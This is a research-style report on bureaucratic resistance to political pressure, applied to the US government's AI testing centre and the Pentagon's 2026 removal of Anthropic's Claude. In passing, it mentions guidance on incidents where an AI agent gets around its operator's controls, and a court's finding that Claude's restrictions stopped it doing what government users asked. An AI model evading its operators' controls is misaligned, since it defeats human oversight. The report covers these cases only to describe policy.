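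The Brazilian survey found that most officials would object, but it described the same situation to everyone. In a conjoint experiment, respondents read short descriptions of a situation in which several features vary at random, and researchers compare the answers for descriptions with and without each feature. If 50% of people would object when colleagues support them and 40% when colleagues do not, the effect of support is 10 percentage points. Since the other features vary independently, they should balance out between the two sets of descriptions.

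Costa Silveira, Lotta and colleagues (2026), in *The Organizational Dynamics of Bureaucratic Resistance to Undemocratic Pressures*, used this method to study how Brazilian officials would respond to undemocratic demands from their political superiors. Officials were more willing to resist openly when they had support from peers or professional associations, or a credible channel for raising concerns. They were less willing to resist silently when peers disagreed with them, possibly because a colleague might report them. The researchers also varied the agency's expertise, but their abstract does not list it among the factors that made a difference.

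The researchers ran the experiment in 2023, after Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva had replaced Bolsonaro as president, when officials could presumably speak more freely. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, the government supplied email addresses and the team sent 296,048 invitations. Only 2,481 people, less than 1%, completed the survey. Each gave six evaluations, for a total of 14,886, which provide less information than if each had come from a different person. The random variation makes the comparisons fair among those who took part, but we can't know from it whether the other 99% would react in the same way.

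An official's immediate boss also matters. *Does Bureaucracy Strike Back*, by Geys, van Luttervelt and colleagues, reports survey experiments with Norwegian central government staff. Officials given a scenario in which elected leaders were weakening democratic institutions expressed less loyalty to the government. They were also more inclined to sabotage its wishes, voice concerns inside and outside the organisation, and think about leaving.

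The researchers also varied what the manager signalled. Norwegian officials were more likely to raise concerns or consider leaving if the manager favoured going along with the government. A later version of the study, *A Bulwark of Democracy*, added an experiment with American civil servants. They were also more inclined to leave when the manager favoured going along, but less inclined to tell that manager about their concerns. Americans may have been less willing to speak up because they have more to fear from arguing with the boss, though the experiment did not establish this.

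*Ethical transgressions and moral courage in bureaucracies under pressure* (Kucinskas and Silveira, 2025) draws on interviews with 79 American civil servants about Trump's first term and 82 Brazilian civil servants about Bolsonaro's presidency. It examines episodes of moral courage, defined as principled action despite political pressure and personal risk. The interviews point to a similar contrast between the countries. Brazilians tended to act together and in public, while Americans more often acted alone and cautiously. In both countries, supportive professional cultures, strong networks, commitment to the agency's mission and a belief that one's actions could make a difference helped people act this way.

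These findings agree well with the conjoint experiment, but the two studies are not fully independent because they share an author and a country. Interviews about courageous acts are also a poor guide to how common such acts are, because people who went along with everything have less to tell an interviewer and may not want to talk.

### Leaving and doing less

Officials who expect things to get worse may withdraw before anyone gives them an objectionable order. In January 2023 Israel's new government announced plans to limit the Supreme Court's power and replace the ministries' career legal advisers with political appointees. A few weeks later, Alon-Barkat, Gilad and colleagues surveyed 394 middle-ranking and senior officials from 27 ministries for *Career Civil Servants' Socially Embedded Responses to Democratic Backsliding* (2025).

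The researchers considered it too sensitive to ask civil servants directly what they thought of the plans, so they mostly asked whether respondents' families and close friends saw a danger to democracy, assuming that people's views usually resemble those of the people around them. They then asked how likely respondents would be to take a job outside the civil service at a similar salary, and whether they expected to change how much they spoke up and how hard they worked.

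Among officials who scored above the median on perceived threat, 36% had a high intention to leave, compared with 20% of the rest. They were also less likely to expect to speak up more or work harder in the next five years (17% against 28% for each). An increase of one standard deviation in perceived threat was associated with an increase of 0.32 standard deviations in intention to leave, and a decrease of 0.25 in both speaking up and effort.

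These associations are moderate. The study found that worried officials were somewhat more likely to pull back, but around 60% of respondents expected no change in how much they spoke up or how hard they worked.

Fear that promotions would depend on politics partly explained the link with leaving. The statistical evidence that officials wanted to leave because they would lose influence over policy was weaker, but they talked about this a great deal in interviews. One official in a legal department said that if ministers stopped listening to advice, "then you become a technician". This fits Gailmard and Patty's model, in which experts stay only if they have a say over policy.

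In May 2024 the researchers contacted 50 respondents who had left an email address to find out what they had done since the survey, and 43 replied. Of the ten who had expressed a high intention to leave, seven had left or actively looked for work elsewhere, compared with five of the 21 who had expressed a low intention. This was a small group of volunteers, but the results suggest that respondents were not just venting in their original answers.

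The original sample was not random either. The team recruited people through university public policy schools, professional networks and social media, and ended up with too many young and highly educated officials, who were probably more hostile to the government's plans than the average official. Weighting the answers to correct for some of these imbalances did not change the main results.

Many officials who would like to leave cannot easily do so. *Accounting for Institutional Limitations on Agency Under Trump* (2025), a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, describes interviews with US federal employees. About a quarter of those interviewed left their positions during Trump's first administration. Others felt they had to stay because of student loans, approaching retirement or their families' need for a secure job with predictable hours. Those who stayed did not necessarily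 keep the same work, since some political appointees had accused staff of disloyalty or moved them away from their usual duties.

### Interference that nobody reports

An agency may have no complaints of political interference because none occurred or because staff did not report it. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, looked into this at four health bodies: the FDA, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the office responsible for preparing for health emergencies.

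GAO's *Scientific Integrity* (2022) found that none of the four agencies had procedures that defined political interference or explained how to report it. GAO interviewed managers and other staff and set up a confidential hotline. Employees described incidents they thought might be political interference but had not reported. Some feared retaliation or did not know how to report the incidents, and others believed that their agency's leaders already knew about them.

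Only NIH covered political interference in its scientific integrity training, and even its materials did not define the term, according to Government Executive (2022). NIH officials told GAO that "NIH has not experienced political interference". That may be true, but the agency would have had trouble knowing, because it had not told its staff what interference is or where to report it.

GAO did not survey a random sample, so its findings can't show how often interference happened. The employees also decided for themselves what counted as interference, and a scientist may mistake a lawful policy decision for an attempt to change the science, especially if they disagree with it.

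Surveys by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, reached more people. In 2006 it sent a questionnaire to nearly 6,000 FDA scientists, and about 1,000 replied. Almost a fifth said they had been asked, for non-scientific reasons, to inappropriately exclude or alter technical information or conclusions in an agency document. In a 2007 survey of the Environmental Protection Agency, 889 of nearly 1,600 respondents said they had personally experienced political interference in the previous five years.

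Scientists with a grievance were probably more likely to answer, particularly since they knew which group was asking. But even if every scientist who didn't reply had seen no interference, the FDA survey would still imply that about 3% of those contacted, nearly 200 people, had received such a request.

In 2018 the group surveyed scientists at 16 agencies, and several hundred said they had avoided working on climate change, or using the phrase "climate change", though they had not been explicitly ordered to. This is some of the most direct evidence of anticipatory compliance. But only around 7% of those contacted responded, so the survey shows that some scientists censored themselves but is weak evidence of how many did.

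Officials may also stay silent because they think they should. Alon-Barkat and colleagues cite earlier interviews with American officials whose commitment to political neutrality made them reluctant to oppose the Trump administration. Brazilian officials in another study kept quiet under Bolsonaro partly to protect themselves and partly because they thought speaking up would achieve nothing. An observer could mistake silence for agreement in any of these cases.

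### When leaders keep pressing

A leader who meets resistance can try other means, which a survey of what officials expect to do about a single order doesn't capture. In *Political Control and Bureaucratic Resistance*, Bersch and Lotta used more than 100 interviews to study Brazil's environmental agencies under Bolsonaro. Brazil hires civil servants on merit and strongly protects them from dismissal, so they should have been able to resist, and at first they did. Bolsonaro then changed his strategy and eventually dominated many important parts of the bureaucracy.

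Formal protection for staff may lead leaders to apply pressure in other ways. The Stanford Social Innovation Review quotes Costa Silveira as saying that even a tenured official can lose a managerial role. *The Procedural Politicking Tug of War*, which draws on another set of 164 interviews, finds that Brazilian officials defended themselves by appealing to existing rules and procedures. Politicians responded by changing or reinterpreting the rules, and both sides got better at these tactics with practice.

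Dias and Schapiro (2026), in *Resisting democratic backsliding from within the state*, argue that some resistance succeeded in Brazilian environmental politics because several institutions had overlapping authority and no single leader controlled them all. On this account, the courage of individual officials matters less than whether another institution can act when the first gives in to pressure.

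### Why the results differ

In a Brazilian survey, the officials who cared most about public service were the most willing to object, while in an Israeli survey, the officials most worried about democracy were less inclined to speak up. Both findings can hold because the questions were different. The Brazilian officials were asked about one specific order that they were convinced would do harm. The Israeli officials were asked how much they expected to express their views about their unit's work over the next five years. An official could intend to resist a harmful order and still stop offering suggestions in meetings.

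The Brazilian question also left no room for disagreement about whether the policy was harmful, but real officials do disagree. In Israel, religious belief and gender, both closely related to Israelis' political views, accounted for nearly half of the variation in how threatening officials found the government's plans. Some supported the plans, and one of these supporters described seeing civil servants hamper a minister with tricks and leaks to the press, which those civil servants might have called defending the public interest. If leaders' opponents withdraw and their supporters stay enthusiastic, an average over the whole service can hide both reactions.

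Results on job security conflict as well. In Brazil, civil servants who feared dismissal were less willing to sabotage, but an American conjoint experiment by Hollibaugh, Miles and Newswander (2020) found no significant effect from the probability or type of retaliation. Schuster and colleagues suggest that Brazilians have more to lose because good private-sector jobs are harder to find there. That is plausible, but the American survey had a response rate of only 3.7%, and it described a hypothetical risk, whereas the Brazilian study asked people about their own jobs.

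Surveys of serving staff miss the officials who have already left. Hirschman worried that organisations lose their best critics first, and the Brazilian figures suggest how much this could matter. Among officials who said they would quit over a harmful policy, 79% said they would also object to it, compared with 56% of the others. If everyone in the first group really left, about a third of the workforce would go and the share who say they would object would fall from 64% to 56%, still a majority. Schuster and colleagues describe a bureaucracy that decays as its principled members leave, but on their own numbers the decay would be fairly slow unless those who stayed also became more afraid.

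Officials' intentions may also differ from their actions. Researchers can reduce this problem by using agencies' actual decisions as data, but silence and foot-dragging are hard to detect in those decisions. Research reviewed by Alon-Barkat and colleagues finds that, outside democratic crises, career officials seldom leave just because they disagree with their political leaders, though they may work less hard. An official who quits has to find another job, while a small drop in effort can go unnoticed.

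### What might apply to AI testing staff

No published survey appears to have asked staff at CAISI or UK AISI how they respond to political pressure. Press reports of foot-dragging at the Pentagon over the order to stop using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, concern people who used AI, not those who tested it. Any claim about testers must therefore be inferred from the behavior of officials in other jobs.

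The findings on exit probably apply more strongly to AI evaluators. The Israeli survey asked about leaving for a similar salary, whereas an evaluator could often earn much more at a company. Student loans and worries about finding work are therefore less likely to keep evaluators in government. For the same reason, the threat of dismissal may frighten them less than it frightened officials in Brazil. It might still keep some of them quiet, since a company trying to stay on good terms with the White House may hesitate to hire someone who has just criticised the administration in public.

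Losing staff would also do more damage to a small testing unit than to a large ministry. If a third of a ministry leaves, others can usually take over their work, but a testing unit may have only one or two people who know how to run a particular evaluation. But these people also have more bargaining power when they object, because a political appointee who wants the evaluation done can't easily replace them.

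The research on peers and channels gives some reason to expect AI evaluators to object openly less often than Brazilian officials did, because evaluation is a new occupation without the strong professional associations that supported many of those officials. But in a small team, everyone quickly learns what everyone else thinks, which could make it easier to object together, or make quiet obstruction nearly impossible if one colleague supports the order.

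It is less clear whether the findings on sabotage apply at all. Researchers asked about orders that were antidemocratic or, in the official's own view, seriously harmful. An instruction to stop publishing test results is far less extreme, and an evaluator could dislike it while accepting that the government had the right to give it. Political divisions may also work differently. Israeli officials split roughly along party lines, but views on how dangerous AI is follow party loyalty much less closely, as the disagreements within the Trump administration suggest.

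Studying the testers directly would be hard. If a unit had 50 staff and all of them took part in a list experiment like the one above, the margin of error would be about 55 percentage points either way, so an estimate of 30% would be almost useless. A conventional survey could include more precise questions, but a respondent's job title and length of service might be enough to identify them. Confidential interviews, ideally including former staff, would probably reveal more, as they did when GAO asked health officials about incidents they had never reported.

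## How did political pressure change the US government's AI testing centre?

Between mid-2025 and late 2026, the White House gained much more control over who led the centre, what it published and whom its senior staff reported to, but the centre's stated tasks stayed almost the same. The Commerce Department's 2025 list of tasks, reported in Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*, included helping industry write voluntary standards, making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified tests for national security risks. The centre's official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still listed all of these in November 2026.

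Some of this happened through public orders, but the main sources for the steps that affected the centre most directly are anonymous officials.

| Date | Step | Who acted, and how | Reason given | Type of source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI | Commerce Secretary Lutnick, by changing its name and tasks | Old standards held innovators back | Official |
| April 2026 | Collin Burns leaves after four days as director | White House, by asking him to resign | Commerce official: the department picked someone else | Mostly unnamed |
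| May 2026 | CAISI removes an announcement of work with Microsoft, Google and xAI | White House officials, by instruction | Executive order still in preparation | Unnamed |
| 2 June 2026 | Executive order on testing before release | President Trump, by formal order | To promote innovation and security | Official |
| June 2026 | Halt to public model assessments | Cairncross and other officials, by instruction | Agencies were carrying out the order | Unnamed |
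| July 2026 | Gold Eagle starts without CAISI on its list | White House, by assigning work elsewhere | None reported | Press, on a public launch |
| July 2026 | Chris Fall resigns as director | No pressure reported | None | Official confirmation |
| August 2026 | White House finishes its testing framework but does not publish it | White House, by withholding a document | None known | Press |
| Autumn 2026 | CAISI becomes CAISSI | President Trump, by ordering agencies to say "super intelligence" | "AI" no longer describes the technology | Official |
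| October and November 2026 | Senior staff begin to answer to the White House | White House, by changing reporting lines | Poor coordination with Commerce | Unnamed |

### From safety institute to standards centre

The Biden administration set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to assess the risks of AI and publish safety benchmarks. Leading developers voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with it. The institute therefore depended on the president's support and the companies' cooperation. Trump revoked Biden's order on AI within a week of returning to office in January 2025.

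The institute's staff received new instructions before it was renamed. According to Capacity Media's *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'*, Wired reported early in 2025 that staff had been told to prioritise reducing ideological bias in the systems they evaluated. They were also encouraged to do "America First" work, such as testing tools that could strengthen the country's position in AI. A new government is entitled to set such priorities, but "ideological bias" has no agreed measure, so testers may have had to guess which results their superiors would accept.

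The institute's new name nearly kept the word "safety". On 29 May 2025, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported the planned name, citing two unnamed sources. One had seen a draft press release that left the institute's responsibilities largely unchanged. Two days earlier, Lutnick had told an awards ceremony that people wanted somewhere to ask whether a model was safe, adding "we're not going to regulate it", as quoted in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. On 3 June he announced the name Center for AI Standards and Innovation instead. None of these accounts explains the change of plan.

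Lutnick justified the overhaul as a whole by saying that people had used national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations". According to a NIST presentation (2025), he was acting under the president's direction.

Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, writing for an advocacy group in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed the continuation of the institute's core mission, while Investing News Network saw a "sharp ideological divergence". The centre's list of tasks supports MacKenzie on testing, but it also includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. This is an odd job for a testing body, because a foreign regulator may be slower to trust its report on an American model if the same office is arguing that the model needs no regulation.

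### A director removed after four days

Burns became director in April 2026 but held the job for only four days. The Washington Post reported, according to Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?*, that the White House removed him after realising he had worked for Anthropic. The Wall Street Journal, in a story carried by the Hindustan Times, reported only that some officials felt the decision stemmed from the administration's feud with the company. The Commerce Department gave neither reason and said it had simply picked someone else.

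No official in the published accounts cites a conflict of interest as the reason for objecting to Burns, and the department's milder explanation does not depend on one. Such an objection could have been reasonable, since a director who tests his former employer's models has a conflict of interest. Agencies often handle this by having the person recuse himself from the relevant decisions.

His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science during Trump's first term and had earlier spent more than seven years at the Office of Naval Research. The department praised his "scientific leadership". Fall had already worked for Trump, but he was also an experienced scientist, so his appointment doesn't suggest that the White House wanted a director without technical knowledge.

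Burns's removal may still have made it harder for the centre to recruit. Many people who know how to test frontier models learned at one of a few companies. If past work at a particular company can end a director's government career within a week, others with similar backgrounds have less reason to apply. Nobody has published figures on applications to the centre, so this effect is plausible but has not been observed.

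### The June order

In May, White House officials told CAISI to take down an announcement of agreements to work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's xAI, according to people familiar with the matter. The administration was still completing its executive order at the time. The Journal's story does not say whether the agreements themselves stopped.

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*, calls it "slimmed-down" because it asks for voluntary review rather than mandatory testing.

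The choice of who would do the reviewing mattered more to CAISI. The order relies on classified tests and the NSA's judgement, whereas CAISI's tasks cover unclassified evaluations. The order left those tasks in place but gave the new work to the part of the government where a civilian unit has least to offer. A White House national-security memo published the same week also named security officials in its section on AI threats and left out CAISI. Some administration officials complained that the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing.

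### Who wanted the halt

The instruction to stop publishing model assessments came about a week after the order. A temporary pause while agencies carried out the order could be sensible, because if the government is about to set a secret threshold for dangerous cyber capabilities, a public report on a model's capabilities might reveal it. This reason weakened once the White House finished its testing framework in August. In November the Associated Press still described the centre as having stopped publishing its research.

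No named official has explained the halt. When the Journal asked about it, White House spokeswoman Liz Huston said that "the entire administration is working closely together" and that Cairncross was doing excellent work. But in private, some officials were upset with Cairncross for taking more influence over model evaluation, and some saw the halt as a sign that he and his allies wanted still more.

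The dispute was about who should test AI models as well as how much testing to do. The order was a win for Cairncross and Bessent, who wanted more weight on security. David Sacks, who feared that testing would slow releases, had given up his post as White House AI and crypto czar in March but was still advising the administration. He objected to heavy testing whoever ran it, so moving the work from CAISI to the security agencies did not address his concern. The move could even have made the problem worse for him, because those agencies might be quicker to judge a model too risky to release.

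OpenAI wanted CAISI to have more resources and responsibilities, and asked for both in a policy blueprint it published the same week as the order. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, told reporters that the centre could do sophisticated testing. OpenAI had a commercial interest in a stronger centre. It had worked with CAISI since the Biden years, and analysts told the Journal that companies might have to change their release plans if national-security officials took over. OpenAI's support is therefore better evidence that the centre was easy to work with than that its testing was strict.

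### What the centre still published

CAISI still carried out a full evaluation of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, while the halt was supposedly in force. Z.ai published the model on 16 June, and CAISI finished its tests on 8 July and released its assessment on 17 July.

NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the model as probably the most capable "open-weight" model at the time, meaning one that anyone can download and run. The centre's testers found that its overall abilities were similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was about six months older, and that it would help with developing cyberattacks. It also refused fewer sensitive questions about biology than the American models in the comparison. The centre had reportedly been told not to share specific findings about risk like these.

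The halt may have applied only to American models, or officials may have made an exception for a Chinese one or lifted the halt for a time. The published accounts don't settle this. Assessing rival countries' models is one of the centre's official tasks, and it had evaluated another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April. The administration was also debating in July whether to restrict Chinese models, so an assessment of one was useful to it.

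If officials let the centre publish assessments of Chinese models but not of American ones, readers would get a distorted picture even if every report was accurate. The government would tell them about the weaknesses of GLM-5.2 but not about those of its American competitors. In late November, the model assessment featured in the news on the centre's page was still the one of GLM-5.2.

On 16 October the centre, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) also issued guidance for companies, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It sets out ten voluntary practices for cases in which an AI agent in training or testing gets around its operator's controls without being told to. Two of them are notifying the government and sharing information publicly. NIST says the advice draws partly on the centre's experience running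 secure tests of frontier models, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

The Associated Press's statement that the centre had stopped publishing is therefore too broad. But general advice can't replace test results, because it contains no information about the particular model a hospital or foreign government is considering.

### Gold Eagle, Fall's resignation and the hidden framework

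In July, the White House launched Gold Eagle, its programme on software vulnerabilities, without naming CAISI. NDTV took this as a sign that the administration was leaving the centre out of major decisions on AI. The evidence for that is weak, because the White House did name the Commerce Department, which CAISI belongs to, so the centre's staff could have taken part without a separate mention.

Financial Express, citing Politico, reported that Fall, the centre's director, led talks with senior Anthropic executives about restoring access to the company's models after the June export controls. Officials who wanted the centre to say less publicly evidently still found its expertise useful.

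Fall's resignation became public on 20 July, three days after the GLM-5.2 assessment came out. No published account gives a reason for it, and the timing alone does not show that the assessment led to it. Straight Arrow News reported at the time that the Commerce Department said it could name a permanent director within weeks, but NIST's director, Arvind Raman, was still filling in during early November.

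CBS News reported that the White House had still not published its finished testing framework on 10 September. Without the framework, outsiders can't tell what role the centre has in testing, or whether an agency that delays a release is following the agreed procedure. Developers may have seen a copy, but independent researchers and smaller companies would have trouble commenting on rules they can't read.

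### A second renaming

On 29 September Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official communications where the law allows. The stated reason, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*, is that the old term no longer reflects what the technology can do. By mid-October CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

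This renaming looks less important than the one in 2025, because it followed from a rule for the whole executive branch and the centre kept its tasks. The centre's page now uses "SI" even for ordinary commercial systems. Many researchers use "superintelligence" only for a machine far more capable than any person, so readers who know that usage might think a guide to "super intelligence" incidents is about something that doesn't yet exist.

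### The move towards the White House

Reuters, citing the technology news site The Information, reported on 12 October that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to the story, which CNA carried as *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. An unnamed White House official said that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to where the White House makes its AI decisions.

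In the same story, a senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre six months earlier, which would have been around April. If so, Cairncross was acting as one of the centre's managers when he told it to stop publishing in June, and the instruction would be much closer to ordinary supervision than to outside interference.

But the Commerce official had a reason to give this account, since sharing a unit with the White House is less embarrassing for a department than losing it. The Journal's June report that some officials were annoyed at Cairncross for exerting more influence also casts some doubt on the claim, although those officials might have disliked Lutnick's invitation or not known about it. Without a written record of the invitation, it is hard to say how much authority Cairncross had.

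The informal reporting line that two former officials described to the Associated Press in November may be a milder form of the October plan or a separate arrangement. When a published order transfers an agency, Congress and the public know whom to ask about its decisions, but under an informal arrangement the Commerce Department remains responsible on paper for choices that someone else may be making.

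### What the staff did

Staff at the centre mostly seem to have carried on working. They took down the announcement, kept testing models and finished the GLM-5.2 assessment. They also wrote guidance with the NSA, one of the agencies that had gained influence as the centre lost it. No published account describes anyone there refusing an instruction, deliberately working slowly or leaking a test result.

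These accounts don't establish that the centre's staff agreed with what was happening. They would not include objections made in a meeting, and a tester who had quietly left an awkward finding out of a draft would be even harder to detect. The two former officials who asked the Associated Press for anonymity evidently thought that serving staff could suffer for what former colleagues said.

The Associated Press also says the centre "has experienced departures", without giving a number or reasons. A few departures would matter in a small unit, but some turnover is normal where staff can earn more in industry. To tell whether political pressure increased turnover, researchers would need to compare resignations before and after April 2026, and preferably interview the people who left.

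### Less independent, or closer to power?

The critics fear that the centre's findings will be muted, and the supporters hope it will get more prominence and money. Both could turn out to be right, because an adviser can gain influence in private and still lose the freedom to speak in public.

The centre has no statute of its own, so it never had much formal independence. But it had some distance from the president's staff, because it sat inside a technical agency within a department, and it could publish its findings. It now has less distance and less freedom to publish. Cairncross reportedly stopped the centre's assessments in June. If he becomes the boss of its senior officials, anyone who wants to publish an assessment may need his approval.

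Still, there is no public evidence that anyone has changed a finding. The GLM-5.2 assessment includes both favourable and unfavourable results for the Chinese model. For example, it found that the model was potentially harder to jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models, which crude propaganda would probably have left out. This is only weak reassurance about tests of American models, because those findings could embarrass a company that the president has just praised or that is about to launch a product.

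The case for moving the centre closer to senior officials rests mainly on potential benefits. A tester who can warn Cairncross directly about a dangerous model doesn't have to wait for the message to pass through NIST and the Commerce Department. Fall's part in the Anthropic talks suggests that such access can matter. By early November, however, the centre had received neither more money nor a permanent head.

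It is also uncertain whether the move would bring the centre closer to the White House officials with authority over model reviews. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's work on AI, led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Neither Cairncross nor Kratsios is among the four officials chosen to lead it, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force*. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, welcomed Clayton's appointment but said it was still unclear whether the new role would include reviewing the most advanced models. If Clayton takes over that work, the three CAISSI officials could end up reporting to people who no longer make the decisions.

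Congress could make the centre's position more secure, but one current proposal would give the main testing job to the NSA. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act in November. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the bill would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models before release. The NSA would have 30 days to examine each model, with a possible 30-day extension, and companies would generally have to follow its recommendations. The Commerce Department would write the regulations, so CAISSI might help draft the rules for the NSA's tests.

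## How did officials carry out the order to stop using Claude?

In February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Some civilian agencies cut it off within hours. The Pentagon, which depended on it far more, took about seven months by its own account. Some staff delayed on purpose, but the technical work of replacing Claude was slow anyway, and senior officials moved the deadline.

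### The dispute

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could choose and attack a target without a human decision. These limits had already caused trouble elsewhere in the government. *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models' use* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that the company had turned down requests from contractors working for federal law enforcement. Two senior officials suspected it of applying vague rules selectively, for political reasons.

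The argument with the Pentagon began that autumn, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the military's platform for AI tools, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. It said that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that surveillance law didn't account for what AI could do with information about Americans. It also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

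On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he threatened to designate it a supply-chain risk, which bars a supplier's products from military contracts on security grounds, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump posted his order on Truth Social, and Hegseth announced the designation on X about an hour later. Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March.

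### The Pentagon's reasons

According to Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026), the Pentagon mainly argued that the military's own standards and procedures determine how it uses the tools it buys. Officials added that existing rules already prohibited the uses that worried Anthropic. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues on democratic grounds that officials who answer to the president and the public should decide how to conduct a war. It adds that a vendor that can withhold technology or attach conditions to it creates a risk even if it doesn't intend sabotage.

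Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, gave more specific reasons in a four-page memo on 2 March. He wrote that Anthropic had asked for an approval role in military operations. He later explained that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. An Anthropic executive had also questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Michael warned that the company might disable the model or change its behaviour during fighting.

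In September, the D.C. Circuit accepted much of this in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The appeals court noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and that the dispute over the operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work as needed.

Some of these reasons are weaker than others. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) recounts that Anthropic produced evidence that it could not access a model once the military had installed it, and that the government dropped its claim to the contrary. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to the operation. On 4 March, two days after writing his memo, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close". But Anthropic trains every new version of Claude,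 so a buyer who distrusts the company has some reason to worry about the next one.

Courts have since disagreed about whether the designation was lawful. But for the officials who had to carry out the order, changing suppliers was an ordinary instruction. Even the judge who ruled for Anthropic said the Pentagon was free to choose its own AI vendor.

### Civilian agencies

In his post, Trump told agencies to stop using Claude "immediately" but allowed six months for "Agencies like the Department of War", the administration's name for the Defense Department. It was unclear how long civilian agencies had. The legal briefing *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* noted that the government had issued no government-wide instructions.

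Most of the agencies in the court record acted quickly. On the day of the post, the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude, and the General Services Administration, which buys technology for other agencies, announced that it would suspend Anthropic's models on its shared platform. State Department staff received instructions "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access on 3 March, and the Treasury had removed Claude from its systems by the end of that week.

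These agencies acted on a social media post. The law Hegseth cited for his designation gave him no power over them, and the formal paperwork did not yet exist when the first of them cut off Claude. They could move fast partly because an agency whose staff use Claude as an assistant can block it in an afternoon, and partly because their heads are political appointees. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced his department's decision by reposting the president's message.

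The chief information officer of one federal agency told Reuters that the agency would "slow-roll" the phase-out, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle within six months. Reuters did not name the agency.

### Inside the Pentagon

In a memo dated 6 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, told military leaders to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) reported that the memo allowed exemptions only in "rare and extraordinary circumstances". Only Davies could grant them, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*, and a unit that wanted one had to submit a plan for reducing the risk.

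The fullest account of how staff reacted is another Reuters story from March, which Military Times carried. It draws on Pentagon staff, former officials and contractors, many of them unnamed. One official said people were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this", and that some had gone back to searching large datasets with tools such as Microsoft Excel. A Pentagon technologist said some staff were slow to replace Claude because they were still using it to create automated workflows. Others were preparing to return to Claude once the dispute ended. Contractors were also considering removing it in a way that would let them restore it quickly.

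Elsewhere in the military, people were already following the order. On 20 March, Colonel Arlon Smith said the Marine Corps would not use Claude in the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for intelligence analysis and targeting (Rozouvan and Barton, *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*). Three days earlier, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, had said it would take more than a month even to start moving operations in Iran off Anthropic's products (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). The military was fighting a war there and used Claude mainly to sift through intelligence reports.

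### A deadline that moved

Hegseth's six months would have ended on 27 August, and the 180 days in Davies's first memo on 2 September. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) reports that Davies signed a second memo on 2 April, which restarted the count and moved the deadline to 29 September. The extra month therefore came from senior officials rather than reluctant staff. The second memo was almost identical to the first but no longer called Anthropic an unacceptable supply-chain risk. A judge had temporarily blocked that designation a week earlier while leaving the Pentagon free to change suppliers, so Pentagon lawyers may have wanted an order that didn't depend on it.

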